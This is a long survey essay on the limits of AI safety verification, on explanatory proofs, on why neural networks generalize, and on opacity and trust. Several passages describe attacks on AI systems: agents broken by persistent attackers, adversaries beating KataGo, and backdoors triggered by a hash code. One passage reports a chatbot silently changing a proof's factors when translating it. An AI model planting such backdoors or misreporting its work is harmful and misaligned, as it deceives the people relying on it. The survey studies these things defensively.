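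The case for updating depends instead on the empirical premise that each repair makes the next attack harder to find. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Only a small share of the attacks worked, but nearly every agent broke its rules within about 100 tries, which is good evidence that current defenses are weak against a persistent attacker. The KataGo results suggest that repairs may help less than one would hope, since new adversaries still won most games against all three strengthened programs.

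### Kolmogorov complexity and policy compliance

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) builds on Vassilev's work but considers individual decisions. Each decision is a string $x$ that encodes an input, the system's output and a policy, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the policy. For a self-driving car, the input might be a camera image and the output a steering command.

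Hasan assumes that the verifier is a sound formal system that can express statements about compliance and complexity, and that a program can list its proofs. Hasan also assumes that compliant decisions are common. For infinitely many lengths $m$, at least a fixed fraction $2^{-d}$ of all strings of length $m$ must comply, which guarantees that some compliant strings are very complex.

The theorem is that for all sufficiently large $n$, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

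$$P(x)\ \text{and}\ K(x)>n$$

This is true, but it does not depend on compliance. A proof of the whole statement would include a proof that $K(x)>n$, which Chaitin had already ruled out. Hasan then infers that no verifier can certify all compliant decisions above any given complexity. That does not follow, because it is a claim about proving $P(x)$ alone.

Suppose the policy is that the car's commanded speed must not exceed 30 kilometers per hour. Whatever the camera image contains, a verifier can certify every compliant decision by comparing the speed with 30, even though most of the images are extremely complex. All of Hasan's assumptions hold here, because the speed and the policy take up a fixed number of bits and the image can be anything.

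*Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, by Calude and Jürgensen, discusses a similar example from mathematics. Standard axioms prove "$n+1=1+n$" for every number $n$, and the complexity of these sentences grows without limit. Calude and Jürgensen prove that theorems have limited complexity on another measure, which subtracts a sentence's length from its Kolmogorov complexity. On that measure, the sentences about $n+1$ stay simple however large $n$ is. They also prove that the chance that a true sentence of a given length is provable tends to zero as the length grows. This result counts all true sentences, but engineers need proofs of only a few carefully chosen ones.

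Chaitin's limit also does not measure how good a verifier is. Raatikainen (1998) shows in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that the limit's value depends on how one numbers the possible programs. For any given formal system, some acceptable numbering makes the limit zero.

Hasan's claim about certification is true for some policies. If the output is a program and the policy requires that it never print a password, no sound verifier can certify every compliant output. This follows from the reasoning behind Rice's theorem, not from the complexity of the output.

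Hasan recommends that each decision carry its own proof of compliance, which a simple program can check. This is impossible for a compliant decision that has no proof in the verifier's system. The recommendation is still attractive because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A system that refuses every decision without a valid proof will sometimes refuse a safe one, but it will never accept one that violates the policy. This incompleteness makes the system less useful without making it less safe, provided that refusing is itself safe, which may not be true for a car at high speed.

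### Worst cases and adversaries

Impossibility theorems are most useful against promises of complete assurance. Rice's theorem shows that no tool can decide every behavioral property of every program, so a customer can reject a tool that supposedly does this without testing it. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey many such theorems and conclude that those based on deduction exclude 100% guarantees of security. They also find that some theorems are too specific to apply widely or depend on unstated assumptions. The conclusion about security needs a qualification, because a guarantee limited to one program and one precise property can be complete relative to its assumptions.

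Rice's theorem also gives a reason to monitor systems while they are in use. No checker can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will print the password, but a monitor can recognize and block the password when the program tries to print it. This works for any harm that a monitor can recognize in time. The no-free-lunch theorem gives a different reason to monitor systems. Every learned model depends on assumptions that hold in some situations and fail in others, so its users need to notice when the situation changes.

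A common objection to all these results is that they concern the worst case, such as a program that searches set theory for contradictions, which few companies would write. Verifying neural networks is also intractable in the worst case unless P equals NP, yet the best tool in the 2026 competition settled 94% of the regular problems.

An adversary may look for the worst case, or build it. A dishonest supplier could sell a program that behaves well unless a cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored code. A hash function turns any input into a short code, and designers try to ensure that nobody can find an input with a given code except by guessing. The supplier chose the trigger and so knows it, but with a 256-bit code, a buyer would need around $10^{77}$ guesses to find it. The attack works because this search is too long to carry out, and doesn't require undecidability.

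Buyers can protect themselves by accepting only programs that come with a proof of the property they need. An honest supplier can write the program so that the property is easier to prove, but a dishonest supplier whose program lacks the property cannot supply a valid proof. This works for memory safety, but not yet for the good behavior of a large language model. Someone who uses such a model anyway needs to know how much effort an attacker would need to make it misbehave, and none of these theorems provides an estimate.

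## When a proof explains, and whether learning theory explains neural networks

People want theorems about neural networks to explain the networks' behavior as well as guarantee it. A hospital might accept that its network works and still ask why it works. Mathematicians have long made a similar distinction between proofs that only establish a theorem and proofs that also show why it is true.

### Two proofs of one theorem

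The sum of the first $n$ whole numbers is

$$1+2+\dots+n=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

One proof uses induction. The formula is true for $n=1$, because both sides equal 1. If it is true for some $n$, then adding $n+1$ to both sides gives $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ on the right, which is the formula for the next number. It is therefore true for every $n$.

In another proof, you write the sum forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the $n$ columns adds up to $n+1$, so twice the sum is $n(n+1)$. The blog post *explanations of mathematical explanation* describes a version with dots, in which two identical triangles with rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on fit together into a rectangle.

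Both proofs are complete, but most people feel that only the pairing proof explains the result. Philosophers have tried to identify the difference. Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property of its subject, so that replacing the subject with a related one gives a new theorem by the same idea. Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, added that proofs by induction usually fail this test because they generally require knowing the formula in advance.

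The pairing proof passes the test. With the odd numbers $1,3,\dots,2n-1$, each column adds up to $2n$, so the sum is $n^2$. With the squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, the columns add up to 17, 13, 13 and 17, so the method fails. This shows that the proof depends on equal steps between the numbers.

*The beauty (?) of mathematical proofs* (2015) contrasts Steiner's local account with Philip Kitcher's global one, in which a proof explains if it belongs to a small collection of argument patterns that together yield the mathematics we accept. But some very general patterns explain little. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu pointed to an algorithm by Alfred Tarski that can settle any statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. Few methods unify more theorems, but following the algorithm's steps rarely gives anyone insight into a particular theorem.

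In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), Marc Lange proposed that an explanatory proof exploits the feature of a theorem that strikes us as remarkable, such as a symmetry. Here, one striking feature is that the same formula works for odd and even $n$. If we pair the numbers within a single list, an even $n$ gives $n/2$ pairs, while an odd $n$ leaves a number in the middle, so the agreement looks like a coincidence. If we instead pair the list with its reverse, the same argument covers both cases. *Critique of Lange’s theory of explanation* objects that explanatory proofs differ from others in how well a mind can take them in.

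Lange also argued in 2009 that proofs by mathematical induction generally cannot explain why their theorems are true. An induction usually starts from $n=1$, but it could start from $n=5$ and work both upwards and downwards. If both proofs were explanatory, the case $n=1$ would help explain the case $n=5$ and vice versa, which would be circular. Alan Baker replied that the usual proof is simpler than its rivals, so we can count it as explanatory without counting them too.

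Maarefi defends the view that explanatory proofs identify the more basic facts that make a theorem true, and Lange rejects it. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* reports that Steiner's theory is no longer popular. *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation* argues that mathematicians use many kinds of explanation, some of which are not proofs, and that this variety is a problem for both Steiner's and Kitcher's theories. Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987) doubted that any proof is explanatory in itself, because whether it answers a "why" question depends on what the person asking wants to know.

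These doubts weaken the case for a single definition, but Steiner's test is still useful. We can find out what a result depends on by changing the object and checking whether the result still holds, and we can do the same with neural networks.

### The four-color theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring countries differ. They supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. It can't contain a country with only three neighbors, because we could remove that country, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back in a color its neighbors don't use. Appel and Haken found more than 1,400 arrangements of countries that the smallest map also couldn't contain, and proved that it must contain at least one of them. Checking the arrangements took over a thousand hours of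 computer time.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed the concept of proof. Earlier proofs were surveyable, meaning that a person could go through every step, but this one was not. Belief in the theorem therefore depended partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as belief in an experimental result does.

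Paul Teller replied that surveying a proof is how we check it, not part of what makes it a proof, so computers only extended our means of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that relying on experience was not new, since anyone who trusts a long hand calculation assumes that the person doing it made no mistakes. Both replies seem right about knowledge. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a version of the four-color theorem's proof in the proof assistant Coq, which left little doubt about the thousands of cases.

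But Tymoczko's critics did not show that the proof explains why four colors are enough. Gonthier's version made us much more confident that the theorem is true but hardly helped us understand why. A shorter proof from 1997 still had to check 633 arrangements, and nobody has found a simple reason why they all work.

### A quick check and a slower explanation

The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 often separates proof from understanding in the same way. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant of such a map is calculated from its slopes. If the determinant is nonzero at a point, the map sends nearby points to different places. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points, however far apart, go to the same place.

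Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, describe how Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample on July 20, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}&(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy),\\&y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy),\\&2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{aligned}$$

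Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$. A patient reader can verify this by hand, and Ramos and colleagues checked the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle.

The check does not show why such a map exists. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), published the next day, that the example looks like a "massive miracle". For general polynomials of this size, the determinant could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, and all of them vanish here.

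Tao's post presents an explanation that mathematicians had already begun to work out. Multiplying a linear polynomial $L$ by a quadratic polynomial $Q$ gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been $L$, so three different pairs give the same product. This is why three points go to the same place. But if $L$ and $Q$ have no root in common, a slight change to the pair moves the roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to $L$. The pair therefore never has the same product as another pair close to it.

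To turn this into a counterexample, we have to fix the scale of $L$ and $Q$, take a three-dimensional slice of the possible pairs, and show that the slice is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Only one of the three kinds of slice works. Tao verifies this by calculation but has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

So the account replaces an enormous coincidence with a much smaller one. It passes Steiner's test fairly well, since we can vary the slice and see where the construction fails. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, use simple properties to explain which combinations of $x$, $y$ and $z$ appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Tao's derivation produces the coefficients too.

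### Checked proofs and the prose beside them

Readers usually learn why a theorem is true from a written argument, which may differ from the formal one that a proof assistant checks. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false argument for the true statement that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$. The argument wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, without mentioning the change. Lean accepted this proof, but that did not confirm the written argument.

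Bastounis and colleagues found larger mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. They do not argue that the paper is wrong, and the Lean proof still establishes the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to reuse an estimate from the paper should check it separately.

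They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This is a worst-case result, so a mathematician can still compare a particular paper with its formal version.

The structure of a formal proof also matters for understanding. Logicians have known since the 1930s that, in standard systems of logic, one can remove every lemma from a proof by repeating the lemma's proof wherever the lemma is used. In 1984, George Boolos gave an inference whose proof takes a few pages with lemmas but would be too long to fit in the physical universe without them.

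In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measured how well AI-written proofs use this kind of saving by comparing 96 randomly chosen projects from OpenAI's mathematical library with mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean. Among proofs of at least ten steps, intermediate claims made 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer, compared with 13% of mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available from proving repeated pieces once and reusing them, compared with 73% for mathlib's.

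Part of this gap comes from automatic tools, which write long, repetitive passages into a proof. Among proofs that didn't use them, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib is also unusually polished, but in two research projects written by people, the figure for proofs without these tools was 82%.

Length is only a rough guide to understanding. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in mathlib's proofs are used exactly once, so they save no space, though they may help a reader follow the argument. Aryal's measure also misses the general lemmas that mathematicians apply to different cases, and these lemmas are often the most illuminating.

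Reuse across a whole library is closer to what Kitcher had in mind. In *Lean Census*, Asher and Pellegrino (2026) counted the claims stated inside proofs, where no other proof can use them. The average per theorem was 0.81 to 3.22 in four AI-generated libraries and 0.21 to 0.64 in the three human-written ones. In two of the AI-generated libraries, at least half of the text was in results and definitions used exactly once, compared with about a third in mathlib. However, mathlib's archive of one-off proofs has 0.89 internal claims per theorem, so the purpose of a proof may matter as much as who wrote it. The archive does resemble the rest of mathlib in how few results and definitions its contributors hide from other files. They hide only 3.3%, while the AI systems hid 14% to 37%.

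### From explaining a theorem to explaining a network

A proof can explain why its theorem is true without the theorem explaining anything about a real network. For the theorem to explain a fact about a real network, its assumptions must hold in that network at least approximately, and the property it cites must be responsible for that fact.

Henry Kyburg's 1965 example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose a magician casts a spell on some table salt and then puts it in water. All salt under this spell dissolves, so we can correctly predict that this salt will dissolve, but the spell doesn't explain why, because ordinary salt dissolves too. Universal approximation likewise doesn't explain why networks beat polynomials, because polynomials are also universal approximators.

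Mathematics explains the Kirkwood gaps, regions of the asteroid belt with few asteroids. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation*, orbits there are unstable, so an asteroid that starts in one of these regions is overwhelmingly likely to leave. This explanation doesn't require the history of any particular asteroid. The calculation simplifies the solar system, but the simplifications hardly affect the result. Asteroids in stable regions nearby tend to stay, so instability accounts for the gaps.

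### Perfect fits and double descent

A model interpolates its training data when it fits every example exactly, even those with wrong labels. The interpolation is benign if the model still does well on new cases. Interpolation by deep networks is often benign, as the random-label experiment clearly showed, and the classical theory does not explain why.

Classical learning theory connects small classes of models to small gaps between training error and true error. For yes-or-no questions, the gap is guaranteed to shrink to zero with more data, whatever the distribution, exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. Suppose that a random 10% of labels are wrong, both in training and in use. No model can have a true error below 10%, but a model that interpolates the training data has a training error of zero. Its gap is therefore at least 10 percentage points however much data there is,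 so no bound that shrinks to zero can apply to it.

In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to a related pattern called double descent. As they made models larger, the error on new data first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict. The error peaked when the models were just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then fell again as the models grew.

A standard calculation for linear models reproduces the pattern. Suppose we have 100 training examples, each with $d$ independent inputs of variance 1. The label is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance 1, and the squares of the true weights add up to 1. Gradient descent starts from zero, so if many models fit perfectly, it finds the one with the smallest weights.

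Apart from the unavoidable noise in new labels, the expected squared error has two parts. Noise in the training labels adds $d/(99-d)$ when $d$ is below 99, and $100/(d-101)$ when $d$ is above 101. The part of the true pattern that the model misses adds nothing up to $d=100$, and $1-100/d$ when $d$ is above 100.

| Inputs | Error from noise | Error from missed pattern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
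| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

When there are barely enough weights to fit the data, some of them have to take extreme values. With more inputs, the model can spread the noise over many weights. The total error then falls a second time, but only to 1.00, the same error as always predicting zero, so double descent alone is not a sign that a model has learned anything useful.

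In a second dataset, one input of variance 1 carries the whole pattern, and 10,000 irrelevant inputs each have variance 0.0001. Gradient descent again fits all 100 noisy labels perfectly, but the error beyond the unavoidable noise is now only about 0.02. The method fits most of the pattern with the strong input and most of the noise with the weak ones, which barely affect new predictions. It is biased toward small weights in both cases, and the interpolation is benign in the second because that bias suits the data.

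### The dispute about simplicity

Belkin and Andrew Gordon Wilson have both explained benign interpolation by a preference for simple models. Belkin's argument begins with a preference for small weights in linear models. In kernel methods, the equivalent is a preference for functions with a small norm, a measure of size. These functions are generally smooth, so they don't swing wildly between the training points. Because a larger class of models includes every model in the smaller one, its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth. This argument applies to kernel methods as well as networks, and it would explain why the error can fall again as models grow.

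Wilson argues that deep learning is less mysterious than it looks. A good learner should be able to represent almost anything but favor simple models among those that fit the data. Wilson and Pavel Izmailov reproduced the random-label results with Gaussian processes, a much older and better understood method, so the phenomenon is not peculiar to deep networks. A theorem called the compression bound also supports Wilson's argument. It puts a low limit on the gap between training and test error for a model with a short description, however many other models the network could have represented.

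The philosophers Tom Sterkenburg, Daniel Herrmann and Jan-Willem Romeijn argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that these accounts are incomplete. The classical theorem concerns the size of a class, so a class of 1,000 complicated models gets the same guarantee as a class of 1,000 simple ones. Conversely, the curves $\sin(ax)$ have only one adjustable number, $a$, but form a class of infinite VC dimension. The new accounts concern individual models. They identify a preference for some property, such as small weights, and describe it as a preference for simplicity. They also need the claim that models with this property tend to be right about new cases, and the three philosophers know of no theorem that proves it.

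They reply that the theorem Wilson cites depends on a prior, or equivalently on a code for describing models. The resulting bound is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in that code, and whether they do depends on the problem.

This reply is right about what the theorem establishes. The theorem works because there are few short descriptions, so only a small class of models can have them. Those models don't have to be simple in any ordinary sense. A developer could choose a code that gives a bizarre model the shortest description, and if that model happened to fit the data, it would get the best guarantee.

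But Wilson's explanation has more content than the criticism suggests. Compressibility can distinguish networks that learn real patterns from those that memorize random labels, which an explanation must do. It still doesn't explain why real data allow such short descriptions.

Perhaps no theorem about the algorithm alone could explain why neural networks generalize. When a model's training error is zero, the gap between its training error and its true error equals its true error. Explaining why the gap is small then means explaining why the model is right about new cases, which depends on the world as well as the algorithm. Classical theory can explain small gaps without assumptions about the world only because a model with a small gap can still have a large true error.

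Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn consider three ways to supply what is missing. We could assume that the world is simple, or adopt a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning, as Eddy Keming Chen proposes. Such an assumption is too general to explain much, and it would be circular to support it with the success of machine learning and then use it to explain that success.

The simplicity could instead come from how people collect and organize data. This is plausible for a curated set of photographs, each with one labeled object, but less so for text gathered from the internet with little selection.

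The most promising approach is to look for suitable structure in one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs have characteristic statistics, including correlations among many pixels and regularities that repeat across scales, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. Damien Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks' usual preference for simple functions is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to some other tasks, such as learning from tabular data. These claims are narrower than a general principle of simplicity, but researchers can test them by changing the statistics of the data and retraining the network.

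### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, they argue that a theory is emerging that resembles physics more than classical learning theory. This theory, which they call "learning mechanics", would predict the average behavior of large-scale quantities, such as the loss, rather than prove worst-case bounds. Their evidence comes from exactly solvable models, simplifying limits, empirical laws, theories of training settings such as the step size, and behavior that recurs across many systems.

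One solvable case is the network that multiplies its input by a weight $a$ and then by a weight $b$. Suppose the correct overall multiplier is $s$, the loss is half the squared error, the steps are tiny, and the two weights start equal. Then the product $u=ab$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u)$$

Learning is slow when $u$ is small and speeds up as $u$ grows. Starting from $u=0.001$, the network gets halfway to the target at time 3.5 if $s=1$, but only at time 11 if $s=0.25$. A network with just one weight follows $du/dt=s-u$ and gets halfway at about time 0.7 in both cases. So depth makes the network learn slowly at first and then rapidly, and learn strong patterns before weak ones.

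In 2013, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved the equations for deep linear networks with many inputs and found plateaus and sudden improvements like those in simulations of nonlinear networks. Their solution meets the second condition for an explanation especially well, because removing a layer removes the effect.

The dispute about simplicity left a question open, which researchers can address for kernel methods by measuring the structure of the data instead of assuming that the world is simple. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan showed in 2020 how to predict the average error of these methods from the statistics of the inputs and the target, and tested the theory on handwritten digits. The linear examples above are a simpler case, in which we could calculate the errors of 1.00 and 0.02 from the variances of the inputs and the location of the pattern.

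Studying networks in the limit of very large width has also been useful in practice. In 2022, Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used such a limit to work out how initial weights and step sizes should change with width so that the best settings for a small network are also the best for a larger one. They tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used only 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

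These successes are narrow. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theory still plays little part in everyday deep learning practice, and they list rigorous foundations for AI safety as a goal. Even a mature theory of average performance would leave some important questions open. For example, accurately predicting how often the Go program KataGo wins would not have revealed the strategy that lets amateurs beat it.

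### Whether an idealized limit can explain

No network is infinitely wide, which raises the question of how a theorem about infinite networks could explain a real one. Physicists face the same question about phase transitions. In the standard theory, a perfectly sharp transition, such as water boiling at an exact temperature, requires infinitely many particles. Batterman has argued that such limits are essential to the explanation. Jeremy Butterfield replied that they explain only because large finite systems already behave almost like infinite ones.

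Butterfield's view gives a practical test for neural networks, which is whether a layer has enough units for random variation to be negligible. The random variation in an average of $N$ independent quantities shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. For $10^{23}$ molecules, it is about three parts in a trillion, which a physicist can usually ignore. For a layer of 1,000 units, it is about 3%, which may matter, especially after many layers.

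Whether an idealization is harmless also depends on what we want to explain. The neural tangent kernel can explain why a very wide network reaches zero training loss, but explaining how a network learns features requires a different limit, such as Yang and Hu's. A researcher can test either limit by training networks of several widths and checking whether its predictions get more accurate as width increases, and whether they are accurate enough at the width in use.

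## Opacity, and whether trust needs understanding

A developer can print every weight in a network and still not know why it scored a particular mammogram as suspicious. Philosophers call this opacity, and they disagree about whether it is a reason not to rely on the network.

### Computations that nobody can follow

The idea of opacity comes from work on computer simulations. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, those that bear on whether to believe the result. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes a stronger version, in which a process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements.

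Suppose a network uses each of a million weights once to score a scan. Someone doing one multiplication every ten seconds, without stopping, would finish in about 116 days. They would have the score, but probably no better idea of which steps mattered.

A simulation can be hard to understand for reasons other than its number of steps. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the center of our galaxy. Astronomers compared the simulations with eleven observed facts, and no simulation matched all eleven. The astronomers chose the physical assumptions themselves, but they cannot tell which ones account for the failures.

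Neural networks add a further difficulty because they construct their own features. In Ratti's example from psychiatry, an expert can measure the thickness of the cortex in a brain scan and use that as an input. A network that works from the raw scan may instead build features that don't correspond to any concept in psychiatry. Humphreys called this representational opacity.

The relevant elements depend on what a person wants to know. A hospital needs two counts and none of the weights to calculate the certificate for the mammogram network. A radiologist needs much more information to tell whether the network responded to a tumor or to a mark left by the scanner. The dispute about trust is largely about which of these facts a user needs.

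### Kinds of opacity

Creel (2019), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing an algorithm, knowing the code that implements it, and knowing how that code runs on a particular machine. The developer of a neural network usually knows the code, which mostly multiplies and adds, but not the algorithm that the trained weights implement. The digit classifier in which Szász and colleagues hid a backdoor was also opaque in how it ran. It failed when the same software processed images one at a time, so a buyer who understood the weights and the code perfectly could still have been wrong about what it would do.

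Florian Boge distinguishes ignorance of how a network learned from ignorance of what it learned, and argues that researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby used an artificial task, because it did not matter to them what the network was learning, and measured how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the correct answer during training. They reported two phases, although later work found that the result depends on the type of unit in the network.

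Spencer Chang and colleagues studied what networks had learned about a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They reweighted the data so that one physical quantity carried no information, then measured how far performance fell. In one version of the problem, removing the particle's mass was enough to make the network useless. In another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles flew out. This method requires a list of quantities to try, though not knowledge of how training found them. Boge worries mainly that a network might detect a pattern for which scientists have no concept, so they would not know to list it.

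Anders Søgaard asks which features of neural networks cause opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot explain why it gives a certain output for a certain input, and training-opaque if they cannot explain how the training data led to its weights. Søgaard takes a model that people find easy to understand, such as a small decision tree, and adds network features one at a time. A tree with millions of branches is too big to follow, so size alone can cause inference-opacity. Continuous values, nonlinear units and weights without a defined meaning do not cause it in small models.

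Training-opacity arises instead because networks learn from small batches of examples in a random order. Even a model with two weights can be training-opaque if its final weights depend on an order that nobody recorded.

Søgaard conjectures that no small model is inference-opaque. The networks in the Alignment Research Center's AlgZoo collection have fewer than 1,500 weights, and explaining them well enough to estimate their accuracy is still a research challenge. Søgaard could exclude these networks by defining "small" as having few enough weights for a person to keep in mind, but that definition would also exclude almost every useful network.

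### Which guarantees reduce which opacity

Convergence theorems mostly concern how a network learned. If the loss is strongly convex and the training steps shrink at a suitable rate, training ends at the same weights regardless of the starting point or the order of the examples. Søgaard makes an exception for these cases because the data alone determine the model. The theory of very wide networks similarly expresses each prediction as the network's initial output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. But most practical networks don't meet the assumptions of either theory, and neither would show whether a network had learned to detect tumors or scanners.

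Some generalization bounds give partial information about what a network learned. For example, a network with a short description cannot have memorized all its training labels. A bound from a held-out test gives no such information, since it depends only on the number of errors.

A network can be verified without anyone learning what its hidden units represent or how training set them. For example, a verifier can prove that a collision-avoidance network never reports a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It does this by bounding the network's outputs and splitting the problem into cases. If a user needed to know only that one fact about its behavior, the network is no longer opaque for that user's purpose.

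The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues do help explain what a network learned. To write them, the researchers had to work out that their small transformers attend to the largest number and copy it.

### Relying on a dependable process

Alvin Goldman argued that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A child who counts two apples and then two more can justifiably believe that there are four, even without knowing why counting works, because counting small numbers usually gives the right answer.

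Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this theory to simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019) and called the result computational reliabilism. On this view, researchers may believe what a simulation shows if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to machine learning and opposes the common approach of justifying an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings produced it.

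Users still need evidence that a process is reliable. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) lists three groups of indicators from Durán's work: the quality of a system's design, implementation and maintenance; its use of established science or expert assessment; and the social processes through which communities come to accept it. Acceptance is the weakest of these, because a community can accept a system that does not work. Acceptance is better evidence if people first tried hard to find faults in the system.

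Reliabilists can also point out that we trust people whose thinking we cannot inspect. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. The doctor might start to use eyebrows in diagnosis without realizing it, and asking the doctor would not reveal this. However, long experience with other doctors gives us some idea of how a new one might fail. That experience gives much less guidance about networks, as KataGo's unexpected weakness showed.

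Black hole imaging is perhaps the best example for the reliabilists. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world, but they collect only a sparse sample of the data needed for a picture, so many different pictures fit the sample. The astronomers used several imaging methods with many settings. The results strongly favored a ring, but the positions of bright spots on it varied from method to method, so the astronomers trusted the ring and not the spots. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could add an opaque network to these methods without explaining it, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks.

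This approach copes well with distribution shift because the checks use observations of the object under study, so nobody has to assume that it resembles the objects in the training data. But agreement between methods is good evidence only if they tend to fail in different ways. Two networks trained on the same inaccurate simulations would probably make the same mistakes. Checking also takes time, and astronomers want to use machine learning partly because they cannot analyze their data as fast as they collect it.

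A track record is much weaker evidence under distribution shift. The pneumonia network, for example, did much worse at a third hospital than its internal tests had suggested. Whether a doctor there was using a reliable process depends on how we define the process, as "this network" or as "this network at this hospital". Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and computational reliabilism faces it too. A sensible reliabilist would choose the narrower description and ask for a local test, but such a test is possible only where someone can collect local data before relying on the network.

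### Knowing why it works

In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) object that it is unclear how to judge when a network's tests are extensive and varied enough. A network can also be right for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this a Clever Hans prediction, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the people around it.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model, trained on hospital records, which predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true of the records because hospitals treated patients with asthma more urgently, often in intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

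Testing on more records would not have revealed the danger, as long as the records came from hospitals that also gave these patients urgent care. The distribution would have shifted only once the hospital acted on the model. A doctor who learned that the model treated asthma as a good sign would have seen the problem immediately.

Nick Oh and Helen Jin discuss a similar difficulty in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Networks had learned to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays, and heat maps of the influential pixels highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right. When researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative images, the output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so features such as the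 markers indicated the source. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

A reliabilist can answer that testing at new hospitals exposed this fault. Such testing might not expose a network's reliance on how patients were positioned, which was consistently related to the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. If sick and healthy patients are positioned differently everywhere, a network that detects posture will pass the same tests as one that detects disease. To tell them apart, researchers could edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way, but they would first have to suspect that positioning matters.

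Reliable explanations are hard to obtain, though. Schuster and Boge warn that many explanation methods only approximate a network and may give an illusion of understanding. They propose that each method should give consistent explanations in related cases, and that different methods should then agree. Even a faithful explanation needs interpretation. The heat maps highlighted the letter markers in the same way as cloudy areas of lung, and recognizing that only the lungs were relevant took medical knowledge.

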